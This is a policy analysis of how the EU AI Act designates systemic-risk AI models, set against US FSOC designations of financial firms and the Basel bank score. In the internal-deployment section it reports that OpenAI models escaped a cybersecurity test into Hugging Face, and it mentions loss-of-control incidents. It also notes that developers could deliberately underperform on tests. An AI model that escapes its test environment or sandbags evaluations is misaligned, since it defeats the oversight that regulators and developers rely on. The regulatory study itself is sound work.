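Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission has to investigate before it designates a company below the thresholds, and the company then has six months to comply. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no period for a company to prepare. One can defend the difference because designation isn't a penalty, but it can require a company to start evaluating and securing its model.

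The regulation may still matter before a designation, because the Commission could evaluate a model it is considering designating. It can demand access to the source code, the weights and the system state while the model runs, and make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' actions. It can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate call for candidates, so the same expert could vote for an alert and then help test whether the alert was justified. The regulation's list of factors for judging independence covers links with developers and earlier evaluations for the Commission, but not an earlier vote on an alert.

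A developer can first ask for reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

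Suppose the Commission designates the invented model on 1 March 2027, and new leading models far outperform it by May. The developer can't request a reassessment until 1 September. If the Commission then reassesses the model and maintains the designation on 1 December, the developer can't ask again until 1 June 2028. The leading models' progress would probably count as a new reason, as would the loss of most of the model's business users. An argument that the Commission misread the original test scores would not count because it relies on old facts, so the developer would have to challenge the designation in court, as ByteDance did.

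### The enforcement record

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of that data or taken part in informal talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, adds that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about the duties specific to such models. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea of which models were in that class.

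The AI Office has since turned to the loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon that on 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said investigations were possible but requests for information always came first. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its earlier requests.

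All these steps concern how companies behave, and none would put a model that falls below the compute line in the systemic-risk class. The Commission's November pages about the panel mention neither a designation nor publication of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Either could still exist, because those pages aren't a register of decisions. An online claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026 has no known official source.

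The incidents give some idea of how hard it will be to find such models. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most closely watched AI companies. If the Commission lacks a full picture of what their models have done, it could easily overlook a small company with an unusually efficient model. The AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help, because staff are often the first to know that a model has done better than expected.

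### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model, and if it doesn't, the Commission can't designate it.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models used only inside the company that developed them. The argument against is that a model used only by the developer's staff hasn't, in the ordinary sense, gone on the market. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market". For AI systems, which combine a model with software and other components, it also applies to "putting into service", but the Article doesn't use that phrase for models. Article 3(63) also excludes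 models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The argument for coverage takes more steps:

1. To do useful work, such as writing code for the next model, an in-house model usually needs access to tools, data and computers. A model connected to these is part of an AI system.
2. Supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service under Article 3(11).
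3. Recital 97 of the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Pistillo finds this persuasive, and adds that the opposite reading would cover weaker models inside a company's systems but leave out the most capable ones. But the third step depends on a recital, which can help interpret an article but can't override it. A company could therefore argue that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule for models. The argument is also weaker for a company that uses its model only in California, because the second step requires use in the EU.

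Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This makes designation circular below the compute line. An exempt in-house model would lose its exemption if the Commission designated it, but the Commission can designate it only if the Act already applies. Above the line, the problem doesn't arise because the presumption classifies the model as having systemic risk without a decision.

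A separate exemption covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. On that reading, a model a company uses to build its next commercial model would not be exempt.

The dispute gained practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to an "internal-only research model". She argues that companies can't assume the Act excludes what they keep in-house. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that other legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's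 powers extend.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who takes a middle position. The official says the Commission won't apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but they will apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. An escape into another company's live systems is arguably closer to real-world conditions than to a test.

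The official's view would let the Commission act after an escape, but would do little to prevent the first escape. The systemic-risk duties are mostly precautions, such as evaluating and securing a model, and are most useful before anything goes wrong. Companies also can't easily plan for a rule that an accident triggers. Companies that intend to release a model can rely less on this argument, since the duty to assess systemic risks also covers development before release.

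### The case for and against open criteria

Supporters of open criteria can point to models that a compute line is bound to miss, such as small models distilled from larger ones, or biology models that may be dangerous in that one field while using far less compute than a leading chatbot. Open criteria are also harder to game, because a developer can't be sure of avoiding the duties by training a model with just under 10^25 FLOP.

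The objection is that developers, investors and customers can see from Annex XIII what the Commission will consider but can't predict what it will decide. The criteria have no weights, and only the one for business users has a cut-off. Two officials could apply them honestly to the invented model and disagree, one declining to designate it because it is small and the other designating it because it scores well. US regulators faced similar complaints when they used unweighted criteria to designate financial firms.

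For most developers the uncertainty is probably small. A model that is far behind the leaders and has few users is unlikely to be designated under any reasonable reading of the Annex. The uncertainty is a real problem for developers whose models come close to the leaders on much less compute, but it is reasonable to expect them to test for dangerous abilities anyway. The uncertainty would be a bigger problem if the Commission began to designate models mainly for their popularity, because many ordinary models could pass 10,000 business users.

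The Commission could make the criteria more predictable without a new law, because Article 52(4) lets it specify and update them by delegated act. It could, for example, announce that it will normally examine any model that scores within a set margin of the leading models on named tests, and that it won't designate a model for its reach alone. Developers could then check whether their models were likely to be examined, and the Commission could still act on a model that the tests had missed.

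## Designating financial firms as systemically important

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has already designated firms using criteria that, like those in Annex XIII of the AI Act, have no set weights. Congress gave FSOC this power in 2010, after a financial crisis in which the insurer AIG, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and other large firms collapsed or nearly did. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not supervise these firms as it supervised large banks, because they were not bank holding companies. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC place such a firm under Federal Reserve supervision. Lawyers usually call the designated firms systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs. FSOC designated four in 2013 and 2014, and all four had lost the status by the end of 2018.

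### The power in section 113

The text of section 113, in the United States Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), gives FSOC two grounds for designation. One is that "material financial distress" at the firm could pose a threat to US financial stability. The other is that the firm's activities could do so because of their nature, scale, concentration or links to other firms, even if the firm itself is healthy. On either ground, FSOC must consider ten factors:

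- how much the firm has borrowed relative to its own capital (its leverage)
- its exposures off the balance sheet
- its dealings with other large financial firms
- its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and governments
- its importance as a source of credit for poor, minority or underserved communities
- how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them
- the nature, scale and mix of its activities
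- how closely other regulators already supervise it
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding.

FSOC must also consider any other risk-related factor that it thinks appropriate. The Act attaches no weight or figure to any of them.

To designate a firm, FSOC needs the votes of two-thirds of its voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it. With all ten voting seats filled, that means seven votes. FSOC must first send the firm a proposed decision with reasons. The firm then has 30 days to request a hearing, FSOC has 30 days to arrange it, and a final decision must follow within another 60 days. The members hear the case themselves, normally through written submissions. In an emergency, they can skip these steps by the same two-thirds vote.

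FSOC must reconsider every designation at least once a year, but releasing a firm, like designating one, requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary. Four of the ten members, or the Secretary alone, can therefore block a designation or keep a firm designated when most members want to release it.

A firm can sue within 30 days of the final decision. The court may ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, a judge checks that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision, but doesn't decide the case afresh.

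A designated firm must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days and then meet requirements on capital, liquidity, risk management and planning for its own failure. Under a neighbouring section of the United States Code, FSOC must try to recommend standards that don't change sharply when a firm's circumstances change slightly. The AI Act is more abrupt, because a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it crosses the compute threshold.

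### Six numbers that only selected firms for study

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) explained how the council would use its designation power. The council planned to examine firms in three stages, and only Stage 1 relied on fixed thresholds. A firm went on to Stage 2 if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds.

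| Measure | Threshold | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $50 billion | Size, required in every case |
| Credit default swaps on the firm (contracts that pay out if it defaults) | $30 billion | Many other firms may lose money if it fails |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | The firm owes money to its trading partners |
| Total debt | $20 billion | Other financial firms hold much of this debt |
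| Assets relative to equity | 15 to 1 | A loss of about 7% of assets wipes out the firm's capital |
| Debt due within a year, relative to assets | 10% | Lenders can withdraw quickly |

Suppose three firms are below the thresholds for credit default swaps and derivatives:

| Firm | Assets | Total debt | Assets to equity | Short-term debt | Stage 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | $120 billion | $8 billion | 16 to 1 | 1% | Yes, because of leverage |
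| Insurer B | $60 billion | $18 billion | 12 to 1 | 9% | No |
| Hedge fund C | $45 billion | $40 billion | 30 to 1 | 60% | No, because it is too small |

Hedge fund C looks the most fragile of the three. FSOC kept the right to study such a firm regardless of the thresholds, because it recognised that they were imperfect and it had little data on hedge funds. It had tested some of the thresholds on the recent crisis. The leverage threshold, for example, would have caught Bear Stearns, Countrywide, IndyMac and Lehman Brothers, but such thresholds may not fit the next crisis.

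FSOC considered weighting the measures by importance. It chose simple thresholds instead because firms could calculate them and they depended less on subjective assumptions. It declined to adjust the thresholds automatically for inflation but promised to review the dollar figures at least every five years.

In Stage 2, FSOC studied each firm using information that was public or that regulators already had. In Stage 3, it notified the firm and collected information from it directly. For this analysis, FSOC sorted the statutory factors into six categories, which fell into two groups, and the division between them later became important in court. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could replace the firm's services) concerned the damage a failing firm would do. Leverage, liquidity and existing supervision concerned how likely the firm was to get into trouble.

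The thresholds created no presumption, so FSOC carried the burden throughout. Insurer A would have faced no new duties unless FSOC went on to make a case against it, whereas a platform company that exceeds the Digital Markets Act's figures becomes a gatekeeper unless it shows otherwise. FSOC's burden was fairly light on paper, because it had to find only that a firm's distress "could" pose a threat, and judges would review that finding with deference.

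Insurer B could be fairly confident that FSOC would leave it alone, but Insurer A learned very little from Stage 1 about whether FSOC would designate it. FSOC said that no formula could decide a designation. Cleary Gottlieb's memo *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule* (2012) concluded that FSOC had sought to keep "very broad discretion". This design let FSOC set the thresholds low without imposing duties on harmless firms, because a firm just above them faced only further study.

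### The four designations

The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2012) reported in April that FSOC would try to make its first designations that year. FSOC made them in July 2013, three years after the Dodd-Frank Act.

| Firm | Designated | Main concerns | End of the designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | Its size and links to other firms, and customers who could withdraw money and force it to sell assets | FSOC released it in September 2017 |
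| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | July 2013 | A major lender to businesses, with heavy short-term borrowing | FSOC released it in June 2016 |
| Prudential, an insurer | September 2013 | Customer withdrawals and forced asset sales | FSOC released it in October 2018 |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | Losses at firms exposed to it, and forced asset sales | A court rescinded it in March 2016 |

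**GE Capital** shed its designation by changing its business. It had financed much of its lending with commercial paper, short-term debt that investors can stop buying within weeks, as they did in 2008. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and seek release. By the time FSOC removed the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding and stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses.

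Supporters of designation can fairly call this a success, because the firm removed the features that had worried FSOC. It is less clear how much of the change designation caused, since General Electric's shareholders had wanted a smaller finance arm since the crisis, and the sales would probably have made sense to many of them anyway. The case shows that a designated firm can work out how to get its designation lifted if the regulator explains which features caused the concern.

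**AIG** had also changed since 2008, when it received one of the year's largest government rescues, mainly because of derivatives it could no longer cover. It later wound down much of its derivatives business and sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance companies. But much of this happened before or soon after its designation, and three FSOC members voted against ending the designation.

Prudential's 2018 release is the hardest to explain by changes in the firm, because its total assets were larger then than when FSOC designated it in 2013. FSOC applied the same statutory factors both times, but it based the release largely on a new analysis of how much damage customer withdrawals and asset sales would do. Roy Woodall, the member with insurance expertise, had objected in 2013 that the designation assumed customers would rush to withdraw in a way that life insurers had never experienced.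 Jeremy Kress, a scholar of financial regulation, called the release "unwise and illegal" in the title of a 2018 article.

MetLife was the only one of the three insurers to sue, according to Business Insurance (2016). In January 2016, while the case was pending, it announced that it would separate much of its American retail business. Its chief executive cited the risk of higher capital requirements.

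Four cases are too few to show how accurate FSOC's designations were. None of the firms collapsed while designated, but large insurers rarely collapse, and closer supervision may have helped. It is also hard to count the firms that FSOC should have designated but didn't. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve supported money market funds and the market for US government debt, where hedge funds were selling heavily. FSOC had not designated any money market or hedge funds. It may have used the power too little, or designating single firms may be a poor way to deal with a danger that many funds create together.

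### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife sued the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) on 13 January 2015, according to the court docket (*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016). Four finance professors, including the Nobel laureate Robert Engle, filed a brief supporting FSOC, while the association of state insurance commissioners supported MetLife. Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016 (*MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council*, 2016).

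She found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance in two ways without admitting it. First, it hadn't assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, although three of the guidance's six categories were about vulnerability. FSOC had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. Second, the guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". FSOC had added up what other firms could lose if MetLife failed, but hadn't estimated what they would actually lose or shown how those losses would impair the system.

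FSOC replied that it had changed nothing and had never promised to estimate the chance of distress. Section 113 gave this argument some support, because its test is whether distress "could pose a threat", which seems to take the distress as given. The guidance gave it some support too, since it said that leverage can amplify the harm a failing firm does to others, and FSOC could study that without estimating how likely failure was. But the guidance also described leverage, liquidity and existing supervision as measures of vulnerability, and MetLife was entitled to rely on that.

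This part of the ruling is narrow because Collyer accepted that an agency can change its interpretation if it explains why. FSOC could have announced that it would no longer consider vulnerability and then designated MetLife again, subject to the rest of her ruling.

Collyer's other main finding was that FSOC had wrongly ignored the costs of designation. In 2012 FSOC had declined to do cost-benefit analyses because cost wasn't among the factors in section 113. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants. MetLife argued that designation could cost it billions of dollars and so make it more vulnerable, which would make cost a risk-related factor.

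An invented example shows how the two findings are connected. Suppose an insurer's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of collapse at a cost of $1 billion a year. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 each year without designation, designation prevents an expected loss of $250 million a year and isn't worth the cost. If the chance is 1 in 100, designation prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year and is worth the cost. FSOC's approach treats both cases the same, because the collapse would do the same damage. Under Collyer's approach, the result may depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

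The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued on appeal that FSOC could hardly have calculated the costs, because the Federal Reserve sets the standards for a designated firm and FSOC doesn't know them when it decides. Collyer herself noted that the Federal Reserve had not yet set them. The group also argued that she had substituted her own judgment for FSOC's despite the deferential test. The first argument seems stronger, although FSOC could have estimated a range of costs from similar rules for banks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, defended the ruling and accused FSOC of "fundamental violations of administrative law".

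No higher court decided the case. The appeal judges heard it in October 2016 and suspended it in August 2017 at MetLife's request. On 18 January 2018, FSOC and MetLife asked them to dismiss the appeal. MetLife also agreed to join FSOC in asking Collyer to vacate the part of her opinion about costs, while the rest would stand (MetLife, 2018). Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said a majority of FSOC's voting members had recommended the settlement (Insurance Journal, 2018). Section 113 requires two-thirds of the members to rescind a designation, but it sets no such requirement for dropping an appeal against a court ruling that rescinded one.

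### The Basel score for global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, took nearly the opposite approach to identifying banks that matter to the world economy. Its method, first published in 2011, relies on a score, and a bank that scores at least 130 basis points must hold extra capital. A basis point is a hundredth of one percent, so a bank with 1.3% of the total for a large sample of banks scores 130.

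The score covers five categories with equal weight. Several of them combine two or more indicators, but the principle is the same. For each category, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the sample's total, and then they average the five results. An invented bank might look like this:

| Category | Share of the sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2% | 120 |
| Cross-border activity | 1.5% | 150 |
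| Links to other financial firms | 1.3% | 130 |
| Services that are hard to replace | 0.9% | 90 |
| Complexity | 1.7% | 170 |
| **Average** | | **132** |

The bank is just over the cut-off, so it falls into the lowest band (scores from 130 to 229) and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for how risky they are. If these total $400 billion, the extra capital is $4 billion. A bank that scores 230 must hold 1.5%, and the requirement continues to rise with the score.

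Supervisors can override the score, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare and reserves it for exceptional cases in which the score is badly wrong. Supervisors must document their reasons and give little weight to matters that the indicators already cover. The score therefore normally determines the outcome, whereas FSOC used numbers to find firms and judgment to decide whether to designate them.

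A bank can estimate its Basel score fairly well but not exactly, because each score is a share of a total that includes its competitors. If they grow faster than the bank, its score falls even if its own business hasn't changed. The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models has a similar effect.

Supervisors also use judgment to set the weights, but they do so once for all banks. Nobody has shown that cross-border activity deserves exactly the same weight as size. Some banks have such large custody and payment businesses that one category would have dominated their scores, so the Basel Committee capped that category at 500 points.

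### How banks shrink their year-end figures

The Basel score traditionally uses figures from the last day of a bank's financial year, which gives banks a reason to make themselves look smaller on that day, a practice economists call window dressing.

The invented bank needs to lose only three points to fall below the cut-off. One of the three equally weighted indicators of complexity is the face value of derivatives that banks trade directly with one another. If the bank cut these derivatives by 22.5% in December and the sample total stayed about the same, its score for them would fall from 200 to 155. That would lower its complexity score from 170 to 155 and its overall score from 132 to 129. The bank could then rebuild the business in January and still avoid the $4 billion requirement.

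In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a European Central Bank working paper, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) looked for this behaviour by using quarterly supervisory data to compare banks' activities at year-end with those in other quarters. Systemically important banks reduced several activities that count towards the score at the end of the year. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

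Banks have other reasons to shrink in December. Customers trade less over the holidays, and some countries base bank taxes on year-end figures. Those reasons alone wouldn't explain why the banks with the most to gain from a lower score shrank the most, though a bank may respond to several incentives at once.

In the Federal Reserve note *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) used quarterly filings to show that the largest American banks lowered their systemic importance scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by reducing the face value of their derivatives. Derivatives are convenient for this because banks can often cancel offsetting contracts without changing the risk they bear, so a bank can look less important without becoming safer.

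These studies identify a weakness in measuring on a single date, which is easier to fix than a weakness in scoring itself. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year. In the invented case, a bank that cuts its derivatives by 22.5% for one month out of twelve would lower its yearly average by only about 1.9%. Its score would fall by about a quarter of a point and stay above 130. The Federal Reserve had proposed averaging in 2023, along with smaller steps between capital requirements, so that a bank would gain less by falling just below a threshold.

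### The case for open-ended designation

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) made the best case for its own discretion in 2012, when it argued that financial firms differ too much for any single set of numbers to measure the danger each one poses. An insurer, a hedge fund and a finance company can harm the economy in quite different ways, and regulators lack the data to measure some of these harms. Studying each firm also avoids what FSOC called "cliff effects", in which regulators treat a firm just above a threshold very differently from one just below it.

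Discretion is also harder to evade than a fixed threshold. FSOC can still designate a firm that shrinks to $49 billion. GE Capital had to change how it did business to persuade FSOC to lift its designation, while the banks in the year-end studies could lower their scores by temporarily reducing some activities. People who remember how AIG escaped attention before 2008 think a regulator that can act on an unfamiliar danger is worth some unpredictability.

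### The case against it

Steven Kandarian, MetLife's chief executive, called its designation "a textbook case of regulatory overreach", according to Clozel's *Court Drops Government's Appeal of MetLife Case* (2018). The Washington Legal Foundation's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) summarises the group's argument in court that the Constitution bars the government from imposing the burdens of designation without a fair hearing, and that MetLife had not received one. The same council proposed the designation, heard the objections and made the final decision.

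Some of the sharpest criticism of designation comes from FSOC's own members. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quoted them in March 2026, when FSOC proposed to make designation a last resort. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that predicting how one firm's distress would affect the whole system is "an extremely difficult task", so designation "inevitably results in picking winners and losers". He also doubted that rules designed for large banks suit other businesses. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called nonbank designation "ill-advised and flawed from the start".

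Hill's complaint about winners and losers applies when FSOC designates one insurer, because its rivals can sell the same products without the extra costs, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains. A rule that covers every insurer above a certain size treats close competitors more evenly.

The critics are persuasive about fairness and predictability, but if regulators can't predict which firms would endanger the system, as the critics argue, they also can't be confident that undesignated firms are harmless. Regulators can respond by supervising risky activities across all firms, as several critics prefer, but only if they already have the powers to do so.

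### Lessons for AI models

The MetLife ruling has a partial parallel in EU law. The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that when the Commission publishes guidelines for its own decisions, it can't depart from them in a particular case without giving good reasons. If the Commission specifies how it will apply Annex XIII, developers will be able to hold it to that. This makes designation more predictable, but it also gives the Commission a reason to keep its guidance vague, since FSOC lost partly because it had described its method in such detail.

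The ruling on costs is less relevant to the AI Act. FSOC had to decide whether to designate a firm before the Federal Reserve had set the standards the firm would face, while the Act already lists the duties that follow from designation. The Commission can therefore estimate the costs of evaluating and securing a model, even if the benefits remain uncertain.

Designation also singles out an AI developer less than it singled out MetLife. FSOC chose every firm under its regime by name, and most of those firms' closest competitors weren't covered. Under the AI Act, the compute presumption puts the leading developers in the class automatically. A model that the Commission designates would join its strongest competitors, so its developer would have less reason to complain that the regulator was favoring other firms. This is an advantage of combining a designation power with a bright line.

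A finance company like GE Capital can leave designation by selling its loans, but a developer has no close equivalent because it can't undo the computation that trained a model or reliably remove what the model learned. If the Commission designated a model mainly because of its reach, the developer could reduce its number of business users. If the reason was capability, the developer would mostly have to wait for better models to appear or withdraw its own.

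Window dressing isn't much of a problem for training compute, because the total only grows, but it could affect the other criteria. For example, a developer could close inactive business accounts shortly before the Commission counts them. Averaging the count over the year would help against that. It wouldn't help if a developer deliberately did poorly on tests, so the Commission would need its own tests that the developer hadn't seen.

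A single Basel-style score would suit AI models less well than banks. Bank supervisors can make every large bank fill in the same forms, while AI developers often test their models under different conditions. An average would also hide a dangerous strength in one field if the model was weak overall. A separate threshold for each dangerous field would avoid this, though developers would have more thresholds to monitor.

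The greatest difference between financial firms and AI models is speed. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached Stage 3 of FSOC's review, and FSOC designated it 17 months later. An insurer changes slowly enough for a review of that length to remain useful. A small AI model that matches the leading models today may be far behind them in 17 months, and if its developer has published the weights, users will have had copies throughout the review.

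## Political disputes over the line and the criteria

Politics can affect a hybrid trigger when lawmakers write it and when officials update its threshold or decide whether to apply it to a particular firm. The EU has set its compute threshold and is now debating whether to update it. American financial regulators have a longer record of changing how they use a designation power.

### How compute got into the AI Act

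The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of all "foundation models", as they were then called, regardless of size. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted lighter rules. Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and proposed in October to split the models into tiers, with light duties for all of them and heavier ones for the most capable. One draft also had a tier for systems used at scale, which may be why Annex XIII counts business users.

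In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate the uses. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to catch up with American developers and had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of Mistral's advisers.

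Supporters of binding rules replied, with good reason, that a law regulating only uses would put the duties on the party least able to carry them out. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model can't see how the developer trained it and can't easily remove a dangerous ability.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after about three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties, and the three governments got an upper tier that hardly any European company would enter at first, along with a code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. The deal also let the Commission add models below the line, which accommodated people who thought compute was too narrow a test. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, interprets this power broadly and says that a model can enter the tier because of its size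 and reach as well as its capabilities.

At the time, the Commission expected the 10^25 line to catch OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. An exact number probably made the compromise easier, because each government could check which of its companies would be above it. A standard such as "dangerous capabilities" would not have given them that reassurance. Predictable rules help developers plan, but they also let governments and lobbyists see whom a rule will affect and bargain over it.

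Within days of the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. France still joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024. But the dispute was bound to return, because European companies that fell below the threshold in 2023 would cross it once they trained larger models.

### Who can move the line

Article 51(3) gives the job of updating the threshold to the Commission, which must go through these steps:

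1. It consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts a delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. The act takes effect if neither objects.

Objecting is hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), not just of those present. In the Council, 20 of the 27 governments must object, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the population but only two of the twenty votes needed. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power altogether, but only with the same majority it needs to object.

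The procedure therefore lets a determined Commission change the threshold within months, but gives everyone else very little means of making an unwilling Commission act. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary". Somebody could in theory sue it for failing to do so, but judges would probably let the Commission decide what is necessary. If the Commission does nothing, the existing threshold stays in force without a vote.

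The same paragraph lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators, so it could add capability tests by delegated act. It probably could not use a delegated act to drop compute as a basis for the presumption, because the presumption is in Article 51(2) itself and removing it would take a new law.

### The campaign to change the number

According to MLex, France asked the Commission in a paper dated 20 January 2025 to review the threshold urgently and update it before the duties for model developers began to apply on 2 August. The Commission didn't update it by then.

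People who favor strict rules for the leading models also called for a change. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the independent experts who had helped write the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice urged the Commission to change how models enter the systemic-risk class, notably by raising the threshold. They also wanted many more staff for the AI Office. Later that month Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the experts who supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism included Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Article 52(2) already contained a rebuttal mechanism, so these experts presumably wanted a procedure that developers could use in practice.

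France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and the code's drafters also wanted a higher one, probably because a regulator with few staff can watch ten advanced models more closely than a hundred ordinary ones. The two camps would have disagreed, however, about what should happen to the models that then fell below the threshold.

The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider plan to simplify digital rules, which would have to pass Parliament and the Council as legislation. This was sensible if it wanted to limit the argument, because a delegated act would change only the threshold, while a bill would open other provisions to renegotiation. Euronews (2025) reported that the simplification plan came out that November with French and German support. The German government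 also wanted to revise the criteria for high-impact capabilities to cover more than computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission drew up an internal list in early February 2026 of the secondary rules it meant to adopt under the Act that year. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without giving up legal predictability.

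No decision appears to have followed by late November 2026. The July amendments to the AI Act left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The scientific panel's remit includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, but the European Commission doesn't list the threshold among the topics the panel discussed on 23 November. The Commission may still be working on it in private.

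### Raising it, keeping it or replacing it

The argument for raising the line starts from the view that the duties were meant for a few companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that whether the code makes sense depends largely on the threshold, and he assumed that the systemic-risk provisions would apply to only a small number of companies. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, put that number at 5 to 15 worldwide. Detailed evaluations and strong security are reasonable demands on a company that spends billions on training, but they are harder to justify for a company whose model trails the leaders by two years.

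Supporters of keeping the line can point out that the number of companies matters more than the number of models. Several of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted came from the same few developers. A company that already has an evaluation team and a secure data center can apply the safeguards to its next model at a much lower cost than to its first. A count of 200 models might therefore include only 20 or 30 companies, most of them large.

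Opponents of raising the line can also argue that older models stay as dangerous as they were, and that developers of harmless models can rebut the presumption. A line set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. If the Commission keeps the line too low for a year, some companies do unnecessary tests. If it raises the line too far and then lowers it again, it has to impose duties on models already on the market, including some whose weights anybody can download.

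Germany's wish to look beyond compute supports replacing the compute threshold, or at least adding other criteria to it. Capability tests would be closer to the Act's purpose, but there would be no early notice unless compute remained as a first filter.

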